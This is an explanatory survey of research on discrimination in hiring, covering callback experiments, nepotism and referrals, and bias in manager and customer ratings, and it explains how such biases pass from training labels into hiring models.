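An employer who reads "Latonya" may assume the applicant comes from a poor family and react to that. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with birth records that gave the mother's education. Among Black girls in Massachusetts named Kenya, 70 per cent had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 31 per cent of those named Latonya. If employers were reacting to class, Kenya should have received more callbacks, but the callback rate was 8.7 per cent for Kenya and 9.1 per cent for Latonya. Within all four groups of names, names associated with better-educated mothers tended to get slightly fewer callbacks.

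This was a weak test because each group had only nine names. The larger experiment used 19 names per group, and the differences within groups were again no greater than expected by chance. When Kline and colleagues graded the names by contact rate, the names fell into two clusters that largely matched race. This is good evidence that employers do not respond to finer class differences between names. Employers might still assume that anyone with a Black-sounding name is poor, but they would then be judging applicants by a racial stereotype.

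### Equal averages, unequal spread

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a subtler objection in the early 1990s. Employers may believe that two groups are equally productive on average but that productivity varies more within one of them, and this belief alone can create a gap in callbacks or hide one.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by their chance of reaching a productivity of 70. People with a certain résumé average 60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first group and 15 in the second. About 16 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second will reach 70, so the employer prefers the second group. Among people with a better résumé, both groups average 80, so the shares rise to 84 and 75 per cent and the employer prefers the first group. An experiment could therefore find bias in either direction, depending on how good the researchers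 made the résumés.

An employer who reasons this way still treats people differently because of their group, and Kline and colleagues set out to measure that behaviour whatever its motive. The objection matters more to someone who wants to know whether employers dislike a group or think less of it on average. David Neumark proposed a solution in 2012. If qualifications add equally to productivity in both groups, a researcher can estimate the difference in spread from how strongly callbacks respond to better résumés in each group, and correct for it. Neumark applied this method to the Boston and Chicago data and still found discrimination against Black applicants. But the method depends on recruiters reading every résumé. If they stop reading at a Black-sounding name, credentials will have less effect for a reason unrelated to spread.

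### A callback is not a job

Invented applicants cannot attend an interview, so a correspondence experiment ends at the callback. It cannot measure whether employers make up for early discrimination later in the hiring process or discriminate again.

Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018), in *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, looked at studies that followed applicants to a job offer. In the published version of their work, as quoted in *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026), majority applicants in twelve such studies received 53 per cent more callbacks and 145 per cent more job offers than equally qualified minority applicants. On these figures, an experiment that counts only callbacks misses a large part of the discrimination. The comparison has a weakness, because reaching a job offer usually requires testers who apply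 in person, and they are hard to match and keep neutral.

### When employers could not see the names

In 2010 and 2011, the French public employment service tested whether removing names from résumés would reduce discrimination by employers. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, describes the trial. Employers chose whether to take part. Those who agreed received, at random, either ordinary résumés or résumés without names and other identifying details.

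Hiding identities was meant to help minority candidates, but it widened their disadvantage in interview rates by about ten percentage points. The researchers counted immigrants, the children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods as minority candidates.

The researchers give two reasons. First, employers who wanted to discriminate could refuse to take part, and those who volunteered had been treating minority candidates relatively well, so there was little discrimination for anonymity to prevent. Second, these employers seem to have made allowances for disadvantaged candidates. A recruiter who knows that someone grew up in a poor neighbourhood may forgive a gap between jobs or a weak school record, but an anonymous résumé hides the reason to do so. The trial does not show what would happen at a company that discriminates heavily, where hiding names might do more good than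 harm.

### From invented applicants to company records

Real callback records can show a larger or smaller gap than these experiments do, because real applicants differ in their qualifications and choose where to apply. For example, if a company is known for turning Black applicants away, only those with outstanding résumés might apply. Its recruiters could rate each of them below an equally qualified white applicant and still interview Black and white applicants at the same rate. An experiment would detect this discrimination even though the callback records show no gap.

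The experiments also cover only part of the job market, mostly entry-level jobs that employers advertise publicly. They leave out jobs that people find through friends and relatives. Researchers choose names that strongly signal race, but many Black applicants have names that reveal little about their race. Recruiters may not discriminate against those applicants until meeting them.

A model trained on one company's records reproduces the habits of that company's recruiters, which may be far from the national average. The difference would be hard to measure. Even if names had been randomly assigned to the applications, the company would need about 6,500 applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the average one Kline and colleagues found. Since real names are not randomly assigned, even a larger set of records would be enough only if it also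 included everything about the applicants that the recruiters had considered.

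## Nepotism, referrals and shared background

Correspondence experiments use invented applicants, who have no relatives or old friends at a company, so these experiments cannot measure how much such contacts help. Nepotism means favouring relatives, and cronyism means favouring friends and associates. In referral hiring, a company recruits people its employees recommend. Affinity bias is the tendency to judge people more favourably because they resemble oneself, for instance in schooling, hobbies or manner.

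Nepotism and cronyism are usually deliberate, since a manager who hires a nephew knows they are related. Referring a friend is deliberate too, although a recruiter may then read the friend's résumé more generously without noticing. Affinity bias can easily be unconscious. An interviewer may enjoy talking about rowing with a candidate and believe that the good impression came from the candidate's ability.

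### Working where a parent works

*The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers* (Staiger, 2025) used US employment and census records and found that 29 per cent of people had worked for a parent's employer by age 30, and 5 per cent did so in their first stable job. In Canada, *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers* found that about 40 per cent of a cohort of young men had worked for an employer that also employed their father at some time.

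Some of these people would have ended up at the same company anyway, because families share skills and live near the same employers. To allow for this, Staiger compared how often children worked at a parent's current employer with how often they worked at a company the parent would soon join. The parent's skills were much the same in both cases, but the parent normally had a connection only at the current employer. Children were five times as likely to work there as at the future employer. If the rate at the future employer shows how often parent and child would work at the same company without a connection, then connections account for 80 per cent of the cases in which a child works at a parent's current employer.

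Working for a parent's employer need not involve favouritism, since the parent may only have mentioned a vacancy. Most of the parents were also not in charge. *Children Working at the Same Employer as Their Parents Saw Persistent Increases* (2025), the U.S. Census Bureau's summary of the research, reports that only 19 per cent of those who worked for a parent's employer had a parent among the employer's top 1 per cent of earners.

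The benefits were uneven. Among children of the highest-earning tenth of parents, 31 per cent had worked for a parent's employer by age 30, compared with 25 per cent for the lowest-earning tenth. Staiger estimates that starting at a parent's employer raised initial earnings by 24 per cent, mainly because these employers paid all their workers more. Parental connections accounted for 9 per cent of the initial pay gap between men and women, and for 4 per cent of the gap in upward mobility between Black and white boys.

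### Knowing a reviewer

Researchers can seldom see who knew whom when an evaluator made a decision. For *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) obtained the scores that reviewers at the Swedish Medical Research Council had given to applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. The council refused to release the scores until an appeal court ruled in 1995 that they were official documents, which are open to the public in Sweden.

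That year 62 men and 52 women applied for 20 fellowships, and men won 16 of them. Five reviewers gave each applicant a score from 0 to 4 for scientific competence, with separate scores for the research proposal. Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's output in impact points. A paper counted for more points if it appeared in a journal whose papers other scientists cited more often. They then used a regression to separate the influence of output from that of sex, nationality, field, university and ties to the committee. Leaving out a smaller bonus for a letter of recommendation, their best-fitting version was:

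competence score = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 if male + 0.22 if the applicant had a tie to a reviewer

Dividing each bonus by 0.0033 converts it into impact points, the measure of research output. Being male was worth 64 points and knowing a reviewer was worth 67, when the average applicant had 40. A woman therefore needed 104 points, 2.6 times the average, to get the same score as an average man. For the same score, a woman who knew no reviewer needed 131 more points than a man who knew one. Only three of the 114 applicants had as many as 131 points in total.

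Wennerås and Wold called the advantage of having ties to a reviewer nepotism, though it is closer to cronyism as defined here. Reviewers could not score applicants they had ties to, so the other reviewers gave the extra points. The scores do not show whether they meant to do a colleague a favour.

The estimate is rough because only about 14 applicants, or one in eight, had a tie. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the value of a tie ran from 29 to 105 impact points. Applicants with ties also had more impact points on average. The regression adjusts for that, but not for strengths that impact points don't measure.

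Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the study in 2008 with newer grant applications in Swedish medical research. They found no penalty for women, who scored about 10 per cent higher than comparable men, but applicants of both sexes who knew a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15 per cent. The change for women may partly reflect a different set of applicants, since this study looked at scientists leading their own projects. The question of sex bias in Sweden also remains unsettled. *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position* (Holst and Hägg, 2017) updated the 1997 investigation at the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university, and reported a bias in favour of European men.

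Sandstrom (2011) explains that the 1997 and 2008 studies both relied on conflicts of interest that committee members had declared themselves. An undeclared friendship would count as no tie, which would probably make the measured advantage too small.

### Evaluators drawn by lot

People with friends on a committee may be better candidates in ways that no regression captures. Spain's promotion system between 2002 and 2006 offered a way around this problem because it chose committee members by lottery. Anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a public university first had to qualify before a national committee of seven. Ministry officials drew the members from a drum that held one ball for each eligible professor.

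Two candidates may each have a doctoral adviser among the eligible professors, but only one of those advisers is drawn by lot as an evaluator. Both candidates had the same chance of a friendly evaluator, so if candidates whose advisers are drawn do better over thousands of such cases, the tie must be the reason. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, applied this reasoning to 967 exams and nearly 32,000 applications, about 11 per cent of which succeeded. They also followed the research of the candidates who were promoted.

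| Evaluator drawn for the committee | Rise in the chance of promotion | Research over the next five years, compared with others promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral adviser or co-author | 9 points (78%) | Weaker |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points (35%) | Weaker |
| Weak tie, such as an examiner of the candidate's thesis | 2 points (19%) | Stronger |

Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as being one standard deviation better than the other candidates on all four of these measures: publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees. The law required professors to resign from the committee if they were very close to a candidate, but of the 832 assigned by lottery to judge their own doctoral students, only 22 did.

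An evaluator who knows a candidate may be biased, but may also know something useful. Candidates' research after promotion helps to distinguish these explanations. Those promoted with a weak tie on the committee went on to do better work than others who were promoted, which suggests that the evaluator had recognised their promise. This result was only marginally significant overall and was clearest for associate professors, who are earlier in their careers. Candidates promoted with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker records both before and after promotion. They might have had other virtues, such as helping their colleagues, but Zinovyeva and Bagues doubted that these could explain so large an advantage. In the published version (2015), they again concluded that bias outweighed information when the evaluator was close to the candidate.

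Women had fewer ties to evaluators than men did, and benefited less from strong ties. A committee could therefore disadvantage women by favouring its members' friends, even if those members had no view about women.

### Shared hobbies

People can also favour strangers with whom they have enough in common. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. More than half of the 120 ranked "fit" as their most important criterion in job interviews, above analytical thinking and communication. They judged fit mostly by how a candidate liked to spend time outside work. About four-fifths used some version of an "airport test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate.

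Rivera showed some evaluators invented résumés, including one for Blake, who listed lacrosse, squash and crew. A hiring manager at a law firm that prided itself on being "rough and tumble" turned him down because of those sports. A manager at an upper-crust investment bank chose him because she thought his lacrosse would help him get along with people on the trading floor.

Rivera found that evaluators' use of themselves as a standard was "commonly active and intentional", whereas earlier sociological research had described evaluators as drifting towards similar people without realising it. They had done well in the job, so they reasoned that people like them would too. Affinity bias is therefore often deliberate, and people will openly defend it. One banker admitted to skipping the numerical questions when he got on well with a candidate, because he did not want to see the candidate struggle.

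These are mostly accounts of how people said they hired, so they do not show how often fit changed a decision. The importance of fit depended on the type of interview. At law firms, where interviews were informal conversations, 75 per cent of evaluators put fit first, compared with 40 per cent at consultancies, where candidates also had to work through a business problem.

A preference for certain hobbies did not always work against women. At the firm Rivera observed, female applicants from the professional school were more likely than male applicants to be competitive athletes. Whether a sport is a proxy for being male, for being female, or for neither depends on who applies.

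### What a referral can tell an employer

Employers have good reasons to like referrals. An employee who recommends a friend may know that the friend is reliable, and can tell the friend what the job is like. *The Facts About Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2013) examined personnel data from nine large companies. Referred applicants had similar schooling and abilities to other applicants, but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. The 2015 version, *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, reports that referred workers were about as productive as others on most measures, but substantially less likely to quit. Referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, and referred workers in technology jobs produced more patents. In trucking and call centres, referred workers also brought in more profit per worker, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

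So referrals are informative, but more about who will stay than about who will do better everyday work. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, also lists lower turnover as a possible benefit and is more tentative about productivity. Part of the lower turnover may come from having a friend at work, in which case the referral improved the job as well as identifying a suitable worker.

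Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes at random in a grocery chain and found that they reduced staff departures by 15 per cent. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the reduction came from workers who had not been referred. The best-supported explanation was that employees valued having a part in hiring. Larger bonuses produced more referrals but worse ones. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), the researchers concluded that employees made referrals for money and to help their friends. A referral made to earn a bonus probably provides less information about the applicant, but a column marked "referred" does not distinguish it from other referrals.

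### How a favour enters the data

Favouritism can enter training data as a positive label. Suppose a manager interviews a nephew with a weak résumé, and the software records a 1. If the model had given him a score of 0.3, a training step of size 0.1 raises the weight on every yes-or-no feature he has by 0.07, including his college and his last employer. One nephew makes little difference, but if the manager regularly interviews people from the same circle, those weights will rise permanently. If the company holds a fixed number of interviews, each favour also takes an interview from another applicant, who is then recorded as a 0.

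How a bonus for ties to reviewers affects a group depends on how many of its members have such ties. In the Swedish fellowship data, 12 per cent of women and 13 per cent of men had a tie to a reviewer. A model trained on those scores would repeat the penalty for women, but the bonus for ties would add little to that penalty. In Spain, where women had fewer ties, the same bonus would have helped men more.

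Some hiring software learns from scores that outside graders gave to recorded interviews. In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) found through experiments in the United States and India that graders could differ systematically in how they scored candidates. A developer could correct for some of these differences, but only after measuring the graders' characteristics before training. The researchers note that an employer probably does not know these characteristics.

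A company can also record a connection as a feature, most plainly in a column showing whether an employee referred the applicant. A school or former employer can reveal a connection less directly. If several recruiters came from the same consultancy and like to interview people they knew there, a model trained on their decisions will give that consultancy more weight. Applicants who worked there without meeting any of the recruiters will benefit too, and deleting the referral column will not remove this advantage.

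Finally, favouritism can determine which people a model is trained to imitate, because some developers train models on a company's successful current employees. If a bank has hired lacrosse players for years, many of its successful traders will play lacrosse. A developer who compares them with the general population will find that lacrosse distinguishes them, even though it has nothing to do with trading. Comparing them with the bank's less successful traders would help, because many of those also play lacrosse. But it would not help if managers also gave better assignments and reviews to people they liked.

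### From a referral to a weight

Suppose two equally qualified groups, A and B, each send a company 1,000 applications. Group A has more friends inside the company, so employees refer 300 of its applicants and only 100 from group B. Recruiters ignore group membership and interview 40 per cent of referred applicants and 20 per cent of the rest. They interview 260 people from group A and 220 from group B. Group B's interview rate is 85 per cent of group A's, which passes the four-fifths test.

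The company now fits a logistic regression to these decisions. The odds of an interview are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, with a referral and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, without one. The weight on the referral column is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them:

weight = ln(0.67 / 0.25) ≈ 0.98

If the same model gave each year of experience a weight of 0.2, a referral would be worth about five years of experience.

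Suppose for simplicity that applicants differ only in whether they have a referral. The company still interviews the 480 applicants with the highest scores. The 400 referred applicants score highest, so they all get interviews, and the company fills the remaining 80 places at random from the other 1,600.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' interviews | 260 (26%) | 220 (22%) | 85% |
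| Model's interviews | 335 (33.5%) | 145 (14.5%) | 43% |

Group B's deficit grows from 4 percentage points when the recruiters choose to 19 when the model does. This is bias amplification. The recruiters often interviewed people without referrals, but a strict ranking puts every referred applicant ahead of them. A real model would also use experience and other features, which would lead it to select some unreferred applicants, so the gap would usually be smaller.

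The problem would remain even if referrals carried useful information. If referred workers stay longer, a model that predicts retention will also give referrals a positive weight, and group B will still lose interviews because its members lack friends in the company. The employer would then have a better justification for the weight, but would have to decide whether lower turnover is worth the harm to group B.

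### Little evidence from deployed models

There is very little direct evidence that nepotism has passed from hiring records into a deployed model. Wennerås and Wold knew which applicants had ties to reviewers, and Staiger knew where applicants' parents worked, but neither study involved a trained model. Teodorescu and colleagues examined the kind of scores used to train hiring software, but they looked at the graders' characteristics, not at whether the graders knew the candidates.

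To trace the effect of personal connections from hiring decisions to a model, a researcher would need the hiring records, the model trained on them and a list of which applicants had friends or relatives inside the company. The list would be the hardest to get, because a company may record formal referrals but is unlikely to note that an applicant and a recruiter were once on the same rowing team. A model would not necessarily favour applicants with connections. In one hiring trial, candidates without referrals benefited when a model chose whom to interview.

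## Ratings of job performance and of service work

A developer who distrusts a company's interview decisions can instead train a model on how well the people it hired did the job. Few jobs produce a simple measure of quality, so performance is usually measured by ratings from managers or customers. *Gender equity in hiring*, a study of a hiring algorithm, used managers' ratings of their staff from 1 to 5. The researchers acknowledged that the ratings could contain gender bias, but argued that managers judge performance reasonably accurately. Both could be true, because ratings can reflect how well people work and still be too low for everyone in one group.

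### What goes into a rating

A simple equation separates the parts of a rating:

rating = true quality + rater's severity + group term + noise

Severity is the amount a rater adds to everyone's score, so it is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one. The group term is the average amount raters add or subtract for members of a group whose work is as good as everyone else's. Noise is everything else that affects the score, such as a customer's bad mood.

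Suppose two cleaners both deserve 3.5 out of 5, but customers take off 0.1 because of one cleaner's group. Severity varies across customers with a standard deviation of 0.4, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Leaving aside the 0.1 deduction, a single rating has a typical error of √(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.72. Averaging n ratings from different customers reduces this error to 0.72/√n.

| Ratings per cleaner | Typical error from severity and noise | Group term | Chance that the cleaner facing bias has the lower average |
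|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.1 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.14 | −0.1 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.07 | −0.1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.04 | −0.1 | 98% |

After one rating, the order of the two equally good cleaners is close to random. After 400 ratings, the cleaner facing bias almost certainly ranks lower, because averaging removes the noise but not the bias.

Averaging removes severity only when each worker has many raters. An office employee may have one boss for years, and all of that boss's reviews will be equally harsh. If harsh managers run the departments where more women work, women will get lower ratings even if the group term is zero. A developer can correct for this by comparing each rating with others from the same manager. This comparison will not remove the group term, because a manager who marks women down does so within the team.

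Researchers also can't estimate the group term from the ratings alone, because the two groups' work may differ in quality. To separate the group term from a difference in quality, they need something more, such as a later measure of performance, random assignment or a change in the rating scale.

### How much depends on the rater

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one data set and 2,142 in another. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in ratings in the first data set and 53 per cent in the second. The managers' performance accounted for only 21 and 25 per cent, and random error for 11 and 18 per cent.

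These individual tendencies include more than severity. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) describes them as whatever makes one rater's scores for a person rise or fall together without matching other raters' scores. This includes a boss's harshness, and also what psychologists call a halo effect, such as when a boss likes one employee and gives her high marks for everything. In the equation above, that boss's fondness for her would count as noise.

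Later researchers dispute how much of the variation in scores comes from the individual rater. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues argue in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that the statistical method Scullen's team used may have given misleading results. In one of their samples, with 392 people and 1,495 raters, differences between individual raters accounted for about 17 per cent of the variance in scores for each aspect of performance. Whether the rater was a boss, a peer or a subordinate mattered much more. People in these roles see different parts of an employee's work, so some of their disagreement may be informative.

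None of these percentages measures bias against a group. These analyses treat whatever the raters agree on as the employee's performance. If all of a woman's raters lower her score slightly because she is a woman, the deduction is counted as part of her performance.

High agreement between supervisors does not show that their ratings are fair. In nursing, *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* points out, agreement may reflect a shared bias. Supervisors do agree considerably. *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability* of their ratings covered 132 samples and estimated reliability at 0.65, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* found a reliability of 0.61 for ratings that researchers collected for their own studies, but only 0.45 for ratings that employers collected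 for administrative purposes. A developer working from company records will mostly have the noisier administrative ratings.

### Performance and "potential"

A manager can rate women fairly on one measure and unfairly on another. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retailer between 2011 and 2015. Each year, supervisors rated them from 1 to 3 on both performance (what they had achieved) and potential (what they could contribute in future). Women were 7.4 per cent more likely than men to get the top rating for performance, but for potential they were 28 per cent less likely to get the top rating and 12 per cent more likely to get the lowest.

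Ratings of potential counted for more than ratings of performance in the company's promotions. Moving from 2 to 3 on potential raised the annual chance of promotion by about 9 percentage points, while the same step on performance raised it by about 3. Each year the company promoted 12.6 per cent of the men and 11.0 per cent of the women. *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) attributes 0.9 points of this 1.6-point gap to women's lower potential ratings.

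Later outcomes suggest that the women did not have less potential, even though they were rated lower on it. Among employees with the same performance and potential ratings, women received higher performance ratings than men a year later. The same was true of newly promoted employees. Women were also less likely to leave the company. Yet supervisors continued to rate women's potential lower than that of men with the same earlier ratings.

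This test checks one set of ratings against another, so it would be misleading if supervisors rated women's performance too generously. Benson and colleagues think this is unlikely. The company did not show employees their ratings, so supervisors could not have used high ones to raise morale. The appendix adds some evidence from 1,062 workers who had both sales records and ratings at some point. The women among them sold more relative to their targets than the men did, and got higher ratings for performance but lower ones for potential.

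Supervisors may have given men higher potential ratings partly to keep them from leaving. When a colleague got a promotion instead of them, men became 32 per cent more likely than usual to quit, and women 12 per cent more likely. Supervisors gave higher potential ratings to employees the company considered likely to leave, but this accounted for only about 14 per cent of the gender gap in ratings. The summary accompanying *Data and Code for: “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) lists stereotyping as another cause.

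Deleting potential ratings from the training data could remove useful information along with the bias. Benson and colleagues estimated that if the company ignored both potential ratings and gender when promoting people, the gender gap would nearly vanish. But the people promoted would perform worse on average, because potential ratings helped predict performance despite the bias. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would remove the gap and also improve predicted performance, but supervisors who knew about the adjustment could cancel it by rating women even lower.

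### Five stars or a thumbs up

Customers who rate plumbers or drivers have no training in rating, and a company cannot require it. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied customer ratings in *Scale Dichotomization Reduces Customer Racial Discrimination and Income Inequality*, published in Nature in 2025. Their data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

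On a five-star scale, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that white workers got the top rating 86.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 per cent. Because so many ratings are perfect, four stars is a low score, even if the customer means it as praise.

Small differences in ratings had a large effect on pay because the platform gave workers with lower averages a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. The researchers estimated that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

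The platform then changed the scale without warning, so customers and workers could not adjust their behaviour beforehand. Customers now gave only a thumbs up or a thumbs down to show whether they would use the worker again. The racial gap in top ratings virtually disappeared. Among workers who joined after the change, and so had never received star ratings, there was no racial difference in earnings for the same job. Because the platform changed the scale for everyone at once, the comparison is between two periods rather than between randomly chosen groups of customers.

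The gap would have narrowed somewhat even if customers' opinions had not changed. Suppose customers' impressions of the work are normally distributed. If 86.9 per cent of white workers and 83.4 per cent of non-white workers get the top rating, impressions of non-white workers are about 0.15 standard deviations lower on average. A thumbs up requires a less favourable impression than five stars. If 96 per cent of white workers get a thumbs up, the same 0.15 difference means that 94.5 per cent of non-white workers do. The gap falls from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5 because fewer customers have impressions close to the cutoff.

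The follow-up experiments suggest that the scale also changed how people judged. In these preregistered online studies, participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers. The researchers also measured "modern racist beliefs", meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, their account of the research, reports that participants who held these beliefs were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. The beliefs had less influence on a thumbs up or down. The researchers also asked some participants to use five stars but think only about whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger modern racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who were not. Both groups used the same scale, so a change in the dividing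 line cannot explain the difference.

The studies covered only male workers, and participants in an online experiment may hide views they would act on as customers. A two-point scale also gives a developer less information, because it cannot distinguish an excellent plumber from an adequate one. The researchers reply that customers rarely agree on what four stars means. Where a platform needs more detail, they suggest replacing the overall score with several specific yes-or-no questions.

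### Other customers

In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Anikó Hannák, Claudia Wagner and colleagues looked for similar gaps on TaskRabbit, where people hire help for errands and household jobs, and Fiverr, where they buy services such as graphic design. The researchers collected about 13,500 worker profiles and had people judge each worker's gender and race from the profile picture. Black workers had lower ratings than comparable white workers on both sites. On TaskRabbit, women had about 10 per cent fewer reviews than men with similar experience, which could put off customers who prefer workers with many reviews.

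The profiles gave no independent measure of work quality, so this study cannot separate the group term from differences in quality as convincingly as the change of scale does. It does show that the gaps extend to other platforms. They also occur outside gig work. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of an American restaurant chain that found clear evidence that customers may discriminate by race and gender. Platforms can use ratings like these to train the systems that recommend workers to new customers.

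### Students and their teachers

Universities sometimes assign students to teachers at random and give them all the same exam, which lets researchers compare ratings with what students learned. In *Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations* (2019), Friederike Mengel, Jan Sauermann and Ulf Zölitz analysed nearly 20,000 evaluations from the business school at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. Male students rated female teachers about 0.21 standard deviations lower than male teachers, and female students rated them about 0.08 lower. The teacher's gender made no difference to students' grades or how many hours they studied. Male students with a female teacher also gave lower ratings to the course materials, which were identical for everyone on the course.

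Researchers disagree about how large this bias usually is. In a widely cited 2015 experiment by Lillian MacNell, Adam Driscoll and Andrea Hunt, a man and a woman teaching an online course each taught one group under their own name and another under the other's name. Students gave lower ratings when they thought the teacher was a woman. But only 43 students took part, and Bob Uttl and Victoria Violo showed in 2021 that the penalty for a female name disappeared without three students who had given the lowest possible marks on nearly every question. The Maastricht study is much stronger evidence, and it found a modest penalty.

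A modest penalty in individual students' ratings can greatly affect how a university ranks its teachers, because class averages vary much less than individual ratings. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, teachers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, and a class has equal numbers of men and women. The Maastricht figures then imply a penalty of about 0.15 points for a female teacher, which is more than a third of the standard deviation of teachers' averages.

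The rating scale affects the size of the gap here too. In *Scaling Down Inequality* (2019), Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik studied a university that replaced its ten-point scale for rating teachers with a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, women had received lower ratings than men on the old scale, but the gap largely disappeared on the new one. Rivera and Tilcsik explain this by arguing that people associate a perfect ten with brilliance, a trait they associate with men.

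### People who grade interviews

Teodorescu and colleagues studied which kinds of people give high scores to recorded interviews. They used 100 interviews from Aspiring Minds, a company that assesses job applicants and trains software on graders' scores. They recruited 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India, where participants had experience in human resources. Each person judged three randomly chosen interviews, rating how likely they would be to hire the candidate on a scale from 1 to 7.

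In both countries, people who said they relied on their feelings gave higher scores, as did people who always looked for the best possible option. More patriotic Americans gave lower scores, and Americans with more authoritarian views gave higher ones. In India, stronger supporters of women's rights gave lower scores. These are mostly differences in how harshly people grade, which disadvantage a group only if harsher graders rate a larger share of its members. Fewer than a third of the Indian participants passed the attention checks, though the results were similar for those who passed and those who failed. Two members of the research team worked for Aspiring Minds.

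The company's usual method of producing training labels deals with noise and with differences in how severely raters score. At least three raters scored each video, and the company averaged their scores to produce the label. It dropped raters whose scores correlated poorly with those of others or differed too much from them on average. Neither averaging nor dropping raters removes a bias that most raters share, and dropping raters who disagree could make the bias worse if they disagree because they don't share it.

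Teodorescu and colleagues also concluded that the company's model corrected for several human biases, but their evidence does not show this. They subtracted each grader's score from the model's score for the same interview, and found that most grader traits affected this difference and the grader's score in opposite directions. The model's score for an interview is the same whoever grades it, so subtracting the grader's score reverses the direction of every grader effect. The same pattern would appear even if the model were badly biased.

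### Measured output can depend on the manager

An employer could avoid raters by using output as the label, such as the number of items a cashier scans per minute. The label then no longer contains the manager's opinion, but the manager can still influence the work. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente, 2017) studied new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. The cashiers had almost no control over which manager they worked under, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under different managers. They measured the managers' bias with an IAT that tested how strongly they associated North African names with poor work.

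Minority cashiers did worse on shifts when their managers were more biased. They were absent more often, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers' performance did not fall in the same way, so the biased managers were not simply worse at running a shift. The minority cashiers did not report that these managers were hostile to them. Biased managers seem to have interacted with them less, for example by coming to their tills less often, and the cashiers put in less effort.

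Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well over all their shifts, but minority cashiers did better than majority cashiers under unbiased managers. The researchers argue that the company had set a higher standard when hiring minority workers, then lost the benefit of their greater ability when they worked under biased managers.

A model trained on cashiers' average output would miss the effect of a biased manager. Suppose a minority cashier scans 20 items a minute under an unbiased manager and 18 under a biased one, and works half her shifts with each. Her average is 19, the same as that of a majority cashier who scans 19 items a minute under either manager. If the model is meant to predict how well people would work under a fair manager, the minority cashier's label is too low by one item a minute. Collecting data from more shifts with the same two managers would only make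 the estimate of her average more precise. The company could detect the problem if it recorded which manager was in charge of each shift and compared each cashier's output across managers.

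## When a model inherits the bias in its labels and when it does not

A company with biased managers can train a model to predict whom they would hire, or to predict how well their hires perform. The two models can treat the same group in opposite ways, although both learn from the same managers' decisions.

### Label bias and selective labels

Let Y be 1 if a person would do the job well and 0 otherwise. Let L be the label that the company recorded and G the person's group. The data have label bias when equally good people from different groups have different chances of a good label:

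P(L = 1 | Y, G = A) ≠ P(L = 1 | Y, G = B)

Recruiters might mark 10 per cent of capable men and 30 per cent of capable women as unsuitable. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) explains that researchers usually model this bias as a fair label that flips to the wrong value at a rate that depends on the group. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) also assume that the chance of a flip depends only on the true label and the group. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but a real recruiter might be harder on women with career gaps than on other women.

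Selective labels may be perfectly accurate, but they exist only for the people managers hired. Let S be 1 for those people, and let X stand for the recorded features. The developer can estimate

P(Y = 1 | X, G, S = 1)

but needs P(Y = 1 | X, G), the chance of success among all applicants with those features. The two are equal if managers relied only on X and G. They generally differ if managers also used something relevant that the data omit, such as how a candidate answered questions in an interview.

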